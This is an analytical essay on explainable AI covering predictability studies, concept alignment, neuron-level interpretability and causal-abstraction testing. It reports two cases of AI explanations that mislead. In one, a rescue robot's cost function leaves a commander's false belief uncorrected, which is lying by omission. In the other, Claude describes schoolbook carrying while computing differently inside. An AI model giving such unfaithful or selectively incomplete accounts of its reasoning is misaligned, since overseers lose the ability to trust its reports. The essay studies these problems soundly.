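If people start from their own ideas, they should find a machine easiest to predict when it follows one of those ideas, however complicated the machine is inside. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) claim in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available (the idea behind it comes easily to mind), compact (it forms a single idea) and aligned (the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way).

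They tested this on 1,250 people with 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each person studied a feed that one of the algorithms had ranked, without any description of the algorithm. They practised with feedback, and then had to say which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. The algorithms included these:

| Ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
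| number of likes | yes | yes | yes |
| writing quality, as a language model rates it | yes | yes | yes |
| number of first-person pronouns | no | yes | yes |
| likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | yes | no | yes |
| number of likes, plus random noise | yes | yes | no |

People were right 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent when it didn't, which is little better than guessing. The two groups didn't overlap, with accuracy of 79.6 per cent on the hardest algorithm to predict in the first group and 61.6 per cent on the easiest in the second.

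Some of this was inevitable, because nobody can predict random noise and "aligned" nearly means "predictable by someone who has the right idea". The result for pronouns is more interesting, because anyone who knew the rule could apply it by counting, and people failed because they didn't think of it. When likes, views and other signs of popularity played no part in a feed, 44 per cent of people thought they did.

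All three conditions depend on the listener. An algorithm that separates crows from ravens may be predictable only to birdwatchers. Popowski and colleagues classified their algorithms for the American public as a whole, and they tested only one kind of task, in a session of about 20 minutes. Their results are good evidence that an algorithm with complicated workings needn't be hard to predict, but they aren't enough to establish an "if and only if".

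### Which explanations people prefer

Miller's survey encouraged AI researchers to produce contrastive explanations that select a few causes. In an early study of 100 people, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) found that such explanations of a robot's plans could improve understanding and trust while reducing mental effort (*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*).

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six explanations. Overall, people gave the highest ratings to the complete explanation, which listed every factor, but they found it harder to pick out the important information in it.

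The main exception was the loan, where people preferred to hear what would have got them approved, or how they differed from a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. In written comments, 14 people disliked any comparison with others, while 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves.

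These are opinions about written scenarios. Nobody tested what people had understood, but about a fifth of the comments show people judging an explanation by whether it mentioned something they already thought important or unnecessary. One person wrote about the refused loan that "not being employed is the most critical problem".

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An applicant like that will be happy with an explanation that mentions employment, even if the lender's program refused the loan because of an old debt. That explanation is false, but even a true explanation that suits the listener can leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected.

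Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot whose commander has two false beliefs about a building, that one corridor is clear and that another is blocked. The robot's best route uses the corridor that the commander thinks is blocked. It could correct both beliefs. It could also take a slow route through some rubble, which is not the best on either map but is closer to what the commander expects. They let the robot choose by minimising

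*α* × cost of the plan + *β* × cost of explaining it + *γ* × how odd it still looks.

If the penalty for each correction is high enough, the robot clears the rubble and explains nothing. The commander sees nothing strange, so has no reason to ask, and may later send someone down the corridor that is really blocked. The question about the collapsed path carries the same risk, because the robot stops explaining once its plan looks right to the commander, even if the commander is still wrong about other things. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that this could count as lying by omission.

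People can also predict a system's output well while misunderstanding how it works. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, two people whose feed was ranked by first-person pronouns made nearly perfect predictions by placing posts from certain dates lower. This worked because the dates happened to match the pronouns in that set of posts. They could not have discovered their mistake from the test, but their rule would probably fail on next month's posts.

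Making explanations look familiar can also hide a classifier's errors. The saliency maps helped most when the classifier was wrong, and according to Yang and colleagues' theory, they helped because they differed from what people would have drawn. Adjusting the maps to suit people's expectations would remove that difference.

The stricter explanation of Fetch's plan doesn't solve this problem, because it protects only that plan. A rescue robot would do better to check its estimate of the commander's model against the decisions the commander is likely to make next, and to correct any belief that would lead to a bad decision. The robot's builders, like the designers of the flower rules, would have to work out in advance which cases will come up. In a damaged building, those cases should include sending a person down either corridor.

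## Where human and machine concepts differ

A rescue robot can report a blocked corridor to its commander because engineers wrote its map in terms of corridors. A neural network has no such map. It forms its own groupings of the pictures or sentences it learns from, and these may not include "corridor" or "animal". If they don't, an explanation that uses those words may be easy to follow but false.

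### Adding up a classifier's guesses

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) proposes a test that needs only a model's outputs and a hierarchy of concepts that people already use. When an image classifier is uncertain, it divides probability among several labels. A classifier that groups things as people do should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

The method places each label in the human hierarchy and adds up the probabilities at each level. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a shark a 60 per cent chance of being a shark, 20 per cent a whale and 20 per cent a dolphin. In the hierarchy that Boggust and colleagues used, sharks are fish, while whales and dolphins are aquatic mammals, so the picture scores 60 per cent for fish and 40 per cent for aquatic mammals.

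The next step is to measure how much of the confusion disappears at the higher level. The measure of confusion is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The "abstraction match" is the entropy of the labels minus the entropy of the groups. For the shark, it is 1.37 − 0.97 = 0.40 bits. The table compares the shark with two other invented pictures.

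| Labels (60%, 20%, 20%) | Groups | Entropy of labels | Entropy of groups | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak, maple, willow | trees 100% | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| shark, whale, dolphin | fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| elephant, mushroom, cloud | three groups: 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

The classifier's percentages show equal uncertainty for all three pictures. In the first row, the uncertainty is only about the species of tree, so "because it is a tree" could be part of a true explanation. In the last row, no human category covers the confusion. Perhaps the classifier is responding to the colour grey.

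The shark case is harder to judge. Gills and blowholes are hard to see in a tiny picture, so a classifier that uses only pictures may reasonably group sharks with whales. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone who cares only about appearance could change the hierarchy instead of the classifier.

### Pictures, professions and diagnoses

In their first case study, Boggust and colleagues examined a small classifier that correctly labels 67.7 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels in 20 groups. The classifier was confident of a single label or a single group in only 18 per cent of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

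The classifier did best on people and trees. Replacing the labels "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" with "people" removed 74 per cent of its uncertainty about those pictures. It did badly on "medium mammals" and on a group called "vehicles 2". The result for "vehicles 2" is weak evidence about the classifier, because CIFAR-100 puts exactly five labels in every group and so splits vehicles arbitrarily into two groups.

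A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because oaks look like maples and a classifier that went purely by appearance would also keep its confusion within "trees". Groups whose members look different from each other are more informative. The method is also of little use when the classifier is confident. If it gives "oak" 100 per cent, there is no confusion to add up, even if it was responding to the sky behind the tree.

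The second case study tested five older language models on filling in blanks about people's professions and about places. The hierarchy came from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, which supplied more than 1,500 concepts for professions alone. Three specialists in testing language models looked at the results. For one prompt, the model missed the expected answer, "composer", but put all of its probability on kinds of artist. One specialist suggested having a model give the most specific answer that reaches a set level of confidence. Here that would have been "artist", which is less informative than "composer" but true.

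The wider vocabulary also changed the results of a standard test of whether a model prefers specific answers. Researchers usually compare one specific word with one general word, and on that test BERT-large preferred the specific word for between 42 and 72 per cent of prompts, depending on the topic. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the suitable specific words with all the suitable general ones, the figures rose to between 82 and almost 100 per cent. GPT-2 stayed close to half on two of the three topics. The specialists were also surprised to find that models confused lawyers with painters, and suspected that a quirk of the training text was the cause.

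The third case study examined hospital records rather than a model. Hospitals label patients' records with codes from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases, and researchers use a collection of these records to train programs that assign the codes automatically. Boggust and colleagues measured how the codes in 3,372 records were distributed over the ICD-9 hierarchy and showed the results to two professional coders and two managers who oversee the codes nationally.

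The experts noticed how often the records used codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions. One coder called this "a no, no", because insurers want the most specific code available. It happens partly because ICD-9 often has a catch-all code beside the specific ones. The World Health Organization had already made the codes more specific in the next edition, so the experts had rediscovered a known problem. This is some evidence that the method can find real faults in a human hierarchy.

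Only seven experts took part in the last two studies, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with any other. They also note that a hierarchy records an official view that individual doctors may not share, and that it treats membership in every category as all-or-nothing. Such a hierarchy might class both a wolf and a schnauzer as dogs, although most people would consider the wolf a poor example.

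### Training a model on human comparisons

If a model's categories differ from ours, one option is to change the model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, using a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Each choice shows which two pictures seem most alike. Choosing the fern from pictures of a dog, a fish and a fern, for example, suggests that being an animal matters more than shape or colour.

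Training a large model this way takes far more judgements than anyone could afford to collect, so they made most of them artificially:

1. Take a large vision model and adjust its internal representations until it predicts people's choices in an existing set of odd-one-out judgements. This model is the "teacher".
2. Use the teacher to sort a large photo collection into clusters, and draw sets of three pictures in which two tend to be more closely related than the third.
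3. Record the probability that the teacher would choose each picture as the odd one out.
4. Train other vision models to reproduce those probabilities.

The teacher model matched people's choices 61.7 per cent of the time on test data. The best possible score was about 66.7 per cent, because people disagree among themselves.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the retrained models against new human judgements at three levels. Coarse questions mixed very different kinds of thing, fine questions stayed within one category, and boundary questions asked which picture fell outside a category. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

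| Level | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models scored higher than the people on coarse questions because the right answer was whatever most people chose, and individuals often differ from the majority.

Before training, the weakest model was barely better than guessing at the coarse level, though some models were already excellent at identifying where one category ends. Weakness at the coarse level matters because people use coarse categories to keep explanations short. One of the original models represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which share their textures, colours or backgrounds, so "It treated the lizard like other animals" would have described that model poorly. After training, the model represented lizards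 as more similar to other animals.

Scores improved less on fine questions, where the best original model already scored 63 per cent and no model scored higher after training. Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse questions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from near zero (−0.01 to 0.18) to about 0.5.

The new groupings also helped with ordinary tasks. Models got better at learning a category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on photographs chosen to fool classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So, at least for everyday objects, it seems possible to make a model's categories more human without making the model worse.

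These results concern which pictures a model represents as similar. A model could represent lizards as animals and still label a particular lizard by the rock it sits on, so a human-like arrangement makes a human-style explanation possible but doesn't guarantee that it is true. The method also depends on people being good judges of what belongs together. They are with lizards and ferns, but a chess program that learned to compare positions as people do might lose the knowledge that made it worth consulting.

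### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think people should learn the machine's concepts instead. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts. Some belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. Their example of a machine concept comes from the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, when AlphaGo's 37th move surprised expert players. The program may have recognised some general pattern on the board, but nobody has worked out what it was.

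In their view, people who want to discuss such a pattern should name it, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". A name has to be general enough to be useful on many occasions and specific enough to tell the listener something, so its level of detail falls somewhere between a list of the network's calculations and a bare record of its answers. People can also combine the name with words they already have. Naming a concept helps only if the learner is able to understand it.

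A new name also helps keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches the human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer to call what it tracks "sentiment_M", where M stands for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered. An explanation that used the ordinary word would be plausible, and readers would have no reason to ask whether it was faithful.

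In a small demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they used examples of preferred responses to set the numbers for the new words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Anyone could then use the new words in an ordinary request. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. A third, "good_M", stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and using it helped to show what kinds of answer the model rated highly.

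The first two words are poor examples of the problem because people already have words for length and variety. They show that a person can teach a machine a human concept more precisely. Only "good_M" is a machine concept that a person has to learn, by looking at the answers it produces. To explain it to a colleague, that person will probably describe those answers in existing words.

### Will the gap close by itself?

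Hewitt and colleagues argue that larger models won't necessarily come to share our concepts, even though models already write poems and emails much as people do. They say the gap between human and machine concepts may narrow as machines approach human ability and then widen again as machines surpass it. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons that make no sense to people.

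The evidence from vision partly supports them. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites findings that better object-recognition models often match human judgements less well. In the tests with three pictures, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, or slightly better. Both are far behind Google's current models, so the comparison is worth repeating. However, an adjustment that took fairly little compute closed most of the gap at the coarse level, which would be surprising if the models' concepts were deeply alien.

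Another objection is that our existing words are enough, because a long description can stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be hopelessly clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This concession weakens the claim in the paper's title, because it means we could understand AI with our existing vocabulary, though slowly. The slowness is still a serious obstacle, because a person's short-term memory holds only about seven symbols. A paragraph-long definition fills it, whereas a single word leaves room to think about other things. But people must first learn what a new word means, so new words suit engineers who work with a system every day better than someone who wants to know why a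 bank refused a loan.

### Four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any human, for ideas that were new to people but general enough to teach. Earlier researchers had found signs of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. Schut and colleagues then taught the new ideas to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship of some kind.

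Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The study shows that people can understand some concepts that lie outside human practice. But it included only four people, and a strong player who studies difficult positions may improve for reasons unrelated to any new concept. Ruling this out would require a control group of equally strong players who studied equally difficult positions chosen without regard to the concept. Such a group could never be large because there are so few world champions.

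These players are also not representative of ordinary users. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they were the most likely to understand AlphaZero's ideas. A club player would probably need to learn a good deal more human chess first.

### What single neurons respond to

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so little kept its concepts close to human ones. Language models learn from human writing, and researchers reported in late 2026 that their parts are easier to name than most of the field had believed.

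A neural network is made of neurons, small units that each produce one number. Researchers had largely given up on explaining networks neuron by neuron because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have too few neurons for all their concepts, so they pack unrelated ones into the same neuron. If so, a human-style explanation would have no natural parts to refer to.

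Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that this was a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. When Cammarata retrained the same classifier with more modern design features, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions grouped things more coarsely, as people often do, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

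Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many odd combinations developed in steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

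Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentage, which depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This could count as one job or three, depending on whether these are considered part of the same idea. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

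Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided firmer evidence in a follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy, because even a rough description such as "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with one simulated from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

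A neuron that can be named may still not match a human concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in the paper adds the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

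This neuron doesn't need a new word, because "adds the word John" describes it clearly. But no human classification groups password crackers with evangelists, and few people would think of the category if they had to guess what the neuron was for. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't include "John" either. The rule for the social media feed ranked by first-person pronouns was similarly easy to state but hard to think of.

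Named neurons are already useful for some jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons that looked relevant to a task. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model.

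For explaining a particular answer, the number of neurons involved is a bigger problem than their names. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or part of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 38 to 22 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

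Even if every one of those neurons had a good English name, nobody could read 286,000 names to find out why a model chose one word. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about complete maps of a network: biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without thereby understanding it. Someone still has to leave out most of the neurons and group the rest, and the groups that come most easily to mind will follow human concepts. A summary that put the "John" neuron under "religion" would look sensible in an explanation of an answer about the Gospels, but it would omit that the same neuron also helps to name a password cracker.

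## Whether a simplified account is true of the machine

The language model Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the calculation inside the network. One route estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, which involves carrying the 1.

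Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide. Its explanation of a sum therefore describes how a person would have done it. The explanation is short, uses familiar steps and leads to the right total, so a reader has no reason to doubt it.

### Explanations built from the reader's own ideas

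Some researchers deliberately build explanations from what people already think. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked ten people how they spot fake product reviews. They mentioned cues such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. Naveed and colleagues wrote these cues into instructions for a language model, which then explained the verdicts of a program that detects fake reviews. In a study of 166 people, participants found these explanations easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive than the usual method of highlighting influential words, and trusted them more.

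None of these ratings shows whether the detector used the cues. Naveed and colleagues point out that real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. This is a fair criticism of highlighting, but it also suggests that the detector doesn't judge reviews the way people do. If the detector keeps flagging honest reviews of a shop, the owner might ask customers to include more first-hand detail and find that it makes no difference.

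Naveed and colleagues would reply that an explanation should make sense to the person who receives it and need not mirror the program. This may be enough for a shopper, because first-hand detail could be a good sign of a real review even if the detector responds to something else. But the shopper would then be getting advice about reviews rather than an explanation of the detector.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own understanding of language and form a false idea of the machine. They cite experiments in which even random heatmaps over a text could increase people's trust in a model's predictions. They want explanations to be accurate, complete and suited to what the user already believes. An explanation short enough to read can't be complete, but it should be possible to test whether it is accurate.

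### Imitating the outputs

One early approach was to build a simpler program that gives the same answers as the original. LIME, a popular method from 2016, does this for one input at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the original program's answer to each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula show which features of the input made the most difference.

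Suppose a program squares its input. For inputs near 3, the formula 6*x* − 9 fits its output very well, although the program never multiplies by 6 or subtracts 9. For an input of 3.1, the formula gives 9.6 and the program gives 9.61. But for an input of 10, the formula gives 51 and the program gives 100.

Other methods build a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a program's answers to all its inputs. Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, object that even a good imitation may work differently inside. The simpler model might make pointed ears seem important for classifying a picture as a cat, even though the original program has no internal representation of pointed ears.

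Claude's addition is an extreme case, because carrying the 1 and combining the two routes give the same total for every pair of numbers. Even a mistake might not show which method was used, since someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and so does a program whose rough estimate is a little too low. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which method it uses.

### Swapping values inside the network

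Network activity that correlates with carrying a digit may have no effect on the answer, so finding it isn't enough to confirm the simple account either. Causal abstraction tests the account by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changes as the account predicts.

Budding and Zednik describe the method using a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The proposed account is that the network first forms *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. With some numbers filled in, the test goes as follows:

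1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the internal values that are supposed to hold *S*. According to the account, *S* is now 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace those internal values with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the account's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation. Let *L* be the network, *H* the simple account, *i* a change to the network's internal values and *ω*(*i*) the matching change to the account. If *τ* translates the state of the network into the terms of the account, then for every such change

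*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

This is like the condition for simplifying the flower rules, except that the two sides must also agree after someone interferes with the machine.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The table shows what would happen if the copied values held something other than *a* + *b*. It also includes a second source input for comparison.

| What the copied values hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 20, 40) |
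|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 33 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 61 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 52 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 70 |
| nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two numbers in (1, 2, 3) with their counterparts adds 6 to the total. The first source therefore can't show which two numbers the network adds first, but the second can.

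Researchers run many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted, which they call interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the account's answer) ÷ (all swaps tried).

If a network forms *b* + *c*, the account with *a* + *b* would score 100 per cent on pairs like the first and 0 per cent on pairs like the second. So a high score is weak evidence for an account unless the researchers chose pairs for which rival accounts predict different outputs.

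Anthropic used the same kind of test on a geography question. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude works out the state first and then its capital. If it had memorised "Austin" as the answer to that question, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

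### When almost any account passes

To follow the four steps, researchers must know which internal values hold *S*. In a real network, *S* may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore look for a translation, or alignment map, that turns the activity of a whole layer into a new list of numbers, one or more of which stand for *S*. They translate the activity for both inputs, swap the numbers that stand for *S*, and translate back.

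The simplest translation leaves the neurons as they are. A slightly more flexible one rotates the network's activity. When a ship sails north-east, its latitude and longitude both change, but a navigator who turns the chart by 45 degrees can describe the movement with one number. Rotating a network's activity can likewise combine information that was spread over many neurons into one number.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that almost any account will pass the test perfectly if researchers allow every reversible translation. The proof assumes that the network gives the right answers, that it is large enough to fit the account, that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer, and that each layer has some state that would produce each possible answer.

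Roughly, the result holds because if each input leaves a distinct trace, the trace is enough to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore map each trace to whatever the account requires, and map that to a network state that produces the required answer. The translation then does all the computation that the account attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. Kristi then gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The account's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible enough translation, the account scored 100 per cent on language models that couldn't do the task because their weights were still random, so the score can't have shown how they did it.

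One reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. For one of the models, the score with linear translations rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to stop at linear translations, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. The restriction may therefore lead a researcher to reject a true account, though without it they may accept a false one.

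A better reply is to test the account on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on names they hadn't used to find them, the scores were low. Geiger and colleagues, who make this idea central, accept that a network carries out, in a minimal sense, every account that passes, because the account shows how to control the network. But they argue that such an account may explain very little, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

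Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Suppose the child succeeds with shapes and faces. If she does so by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgements, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows. If she fails, she was probably doing something else. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that accounts found with linear translations help predict how language models will do on altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

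Sutter and colleagues draw much the same lesson, and testing on new cases would have ruled out their own absurd results. But as with the flowers, someone still has to choose the new cases, and this is much harder for a model that answers questions about anything than for one that does a task about names.

### A carry that the network doesn't use

Even linear translations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the schoolbook method of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A benchmark for such research had suggested that models might have an internal variable for carrying the 1, but attempts to find it in this model with rotations had failed.

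Sutter, Yao and colleagues seemed to find the carry using a linear translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. For example, the base input 27 + 64 needs a carry and gives 91, while the source input 18 + 11 needs none. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should turn 91 into 81, and such swaps worked well in some layers.

They then removed the part of the network's activity that the translation had picked out. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, though it should have fallen sharply if the model needed this carry to add. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1 per cent.

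An invented example shows how an unused carry can pass the test. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first, *x*, is 1 when the sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, *y*, is an amount that the network adds to its answer, and is normally 0. A researcher's translation replaces *x* and *y* with

*u* = *x* and *v* = *y* − 5*x*,

so translating back gives *x* = *u* and *y* = *v* + 5*u*.

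For 27 + 64, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so *u* is 1 and *v* is −5. For 18 + 11, *u* is −1. The researcher replaces the first problem's *u* with the second's and leaves *v* unchanged. Translating back gives *y* = −5 + 5 × (−1) = −10, so the answer drops from 91 to 81, as the account predicts. But if the researcher had changed *x* directly, the answer would have stayed at 91, because the connection between *x* and *y* comes from the translation.

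Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature, and they produced other, implausible ones. They used the same carry signal to change Llama's answers by amounts other than 10. In another model, they produced apparent evidence for a rule the model does not follow, that sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one.

This doesn't prove that Llama never carries, since it might do so in a way the translation missed. Networks can also make up for removed parts, so a small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive. But the removal test was useful because it showed that the model could do without this variable, even though the swaps had shown that researchers could control the answer through it.

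### Studying a network as a mind

Budding and Zednik argue that people who explain machines should follow cognitive modelling, in which scientists write a mathematical description of a mental process and run it. Psychologists can start from behaviour and neuroscientists from the brain, but a good cognitive model has to fit both. LIME is similar to the psychologists' approach, and methods that look for the inputs that excite a single neuron are similar to the neuroscientists'.

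People want explanations of a machine so that they can predict its behaviour and correct its faults. A bank, for example, needs to predict whether its credit program will treat women and men equally, while a car manufacturer whose vision system misses cyclists needs to know what to change inside it. Imitating the outputs helps with prediction, and studying single neurons may help with correction, but only an account that fits both the behaviour and the mechanism helps with both.

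One of their examples is the induction head, a part of a language model that helps it continue a pattern. When a word appears for the second time, the induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. Researchers first found induction heads in a tiny network and then in full-sized ones. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models became much worse at learning from examples in the text.

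Budding and Zednik have the right standard, but they are less helpful on where the candidate accounts should come from. They recommend doing what psychologists have often done, which is to take a method engineers use for a task and look for traces of it in the mind. For addition, the obvious candidate is carrying the 1, and the researchers who studied Llama found traces of it that meant very little. A familiar method is a reasonable first guess, but researchers should test it against less familiar ones, such as combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Budding and Zednik acknowledge that listing the candidates may not be feasible for anything much more complex than adding three numbers.

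### The case against looking inside

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, think that the inside of a language model is the wrong place to look for explanations. They criticise, among other work, Anthropic's research on Claude, in which the researchers had to group the network's features by hand and give the groups names such as "Texas" to make the results readable. They warn that people can put their own categories into a system and then mistake them for discoveries. They also note that the method gave interpretable results for only about 35 per cent of prompts.

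The warning is justified, and the false carry in Llama is a good example. But it doesn't apply equally to every result. What the network does after a swap doesn't depend on the names a researcher chooses, so if "Texas" had been only a convenient label, replacing it with "California" should not have led to "Sacramento".

Their second argument is that people come to understand a system by using it. They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic adds up a score, and 2 or more means yes:

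- 1 point for an abnormal heart trace
- 1 point for a raised level of troponin, a protein in the blood
- half a point for being over 65
- minus 1 point for a clear cause unrelated to the heart

Under a clinic's fixed scoring rule, a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. A high troponin result raises the score to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed. The clinic later adds a chatbot, and a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were different. It replies that this depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound sensible, but nobody can check them against a fixed rule. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable if it gives people stable things to change and check, whatever its inner workings.

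The clinic's score is a better example of an explanation than most, but it works because the decision comes from adding up the points, so the nurse can rely on "1 point for troponin". Suppose instead that a lender's program responded predictably to every box on the application form but also used the applicant's postcode, taken from another database. Applicants could experiment with the form indefinitely without discovering this. Letting people try different inputs is valuable, but somebody has to check that the inputs they can change include all the ones that affect the decision.

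Pafla and colleagues make a stronger case about everyday use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it took a few hours to understand what its method found for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Patients and loan applicants can't wait that long, so in practice they will get whatever the model writes about itself.

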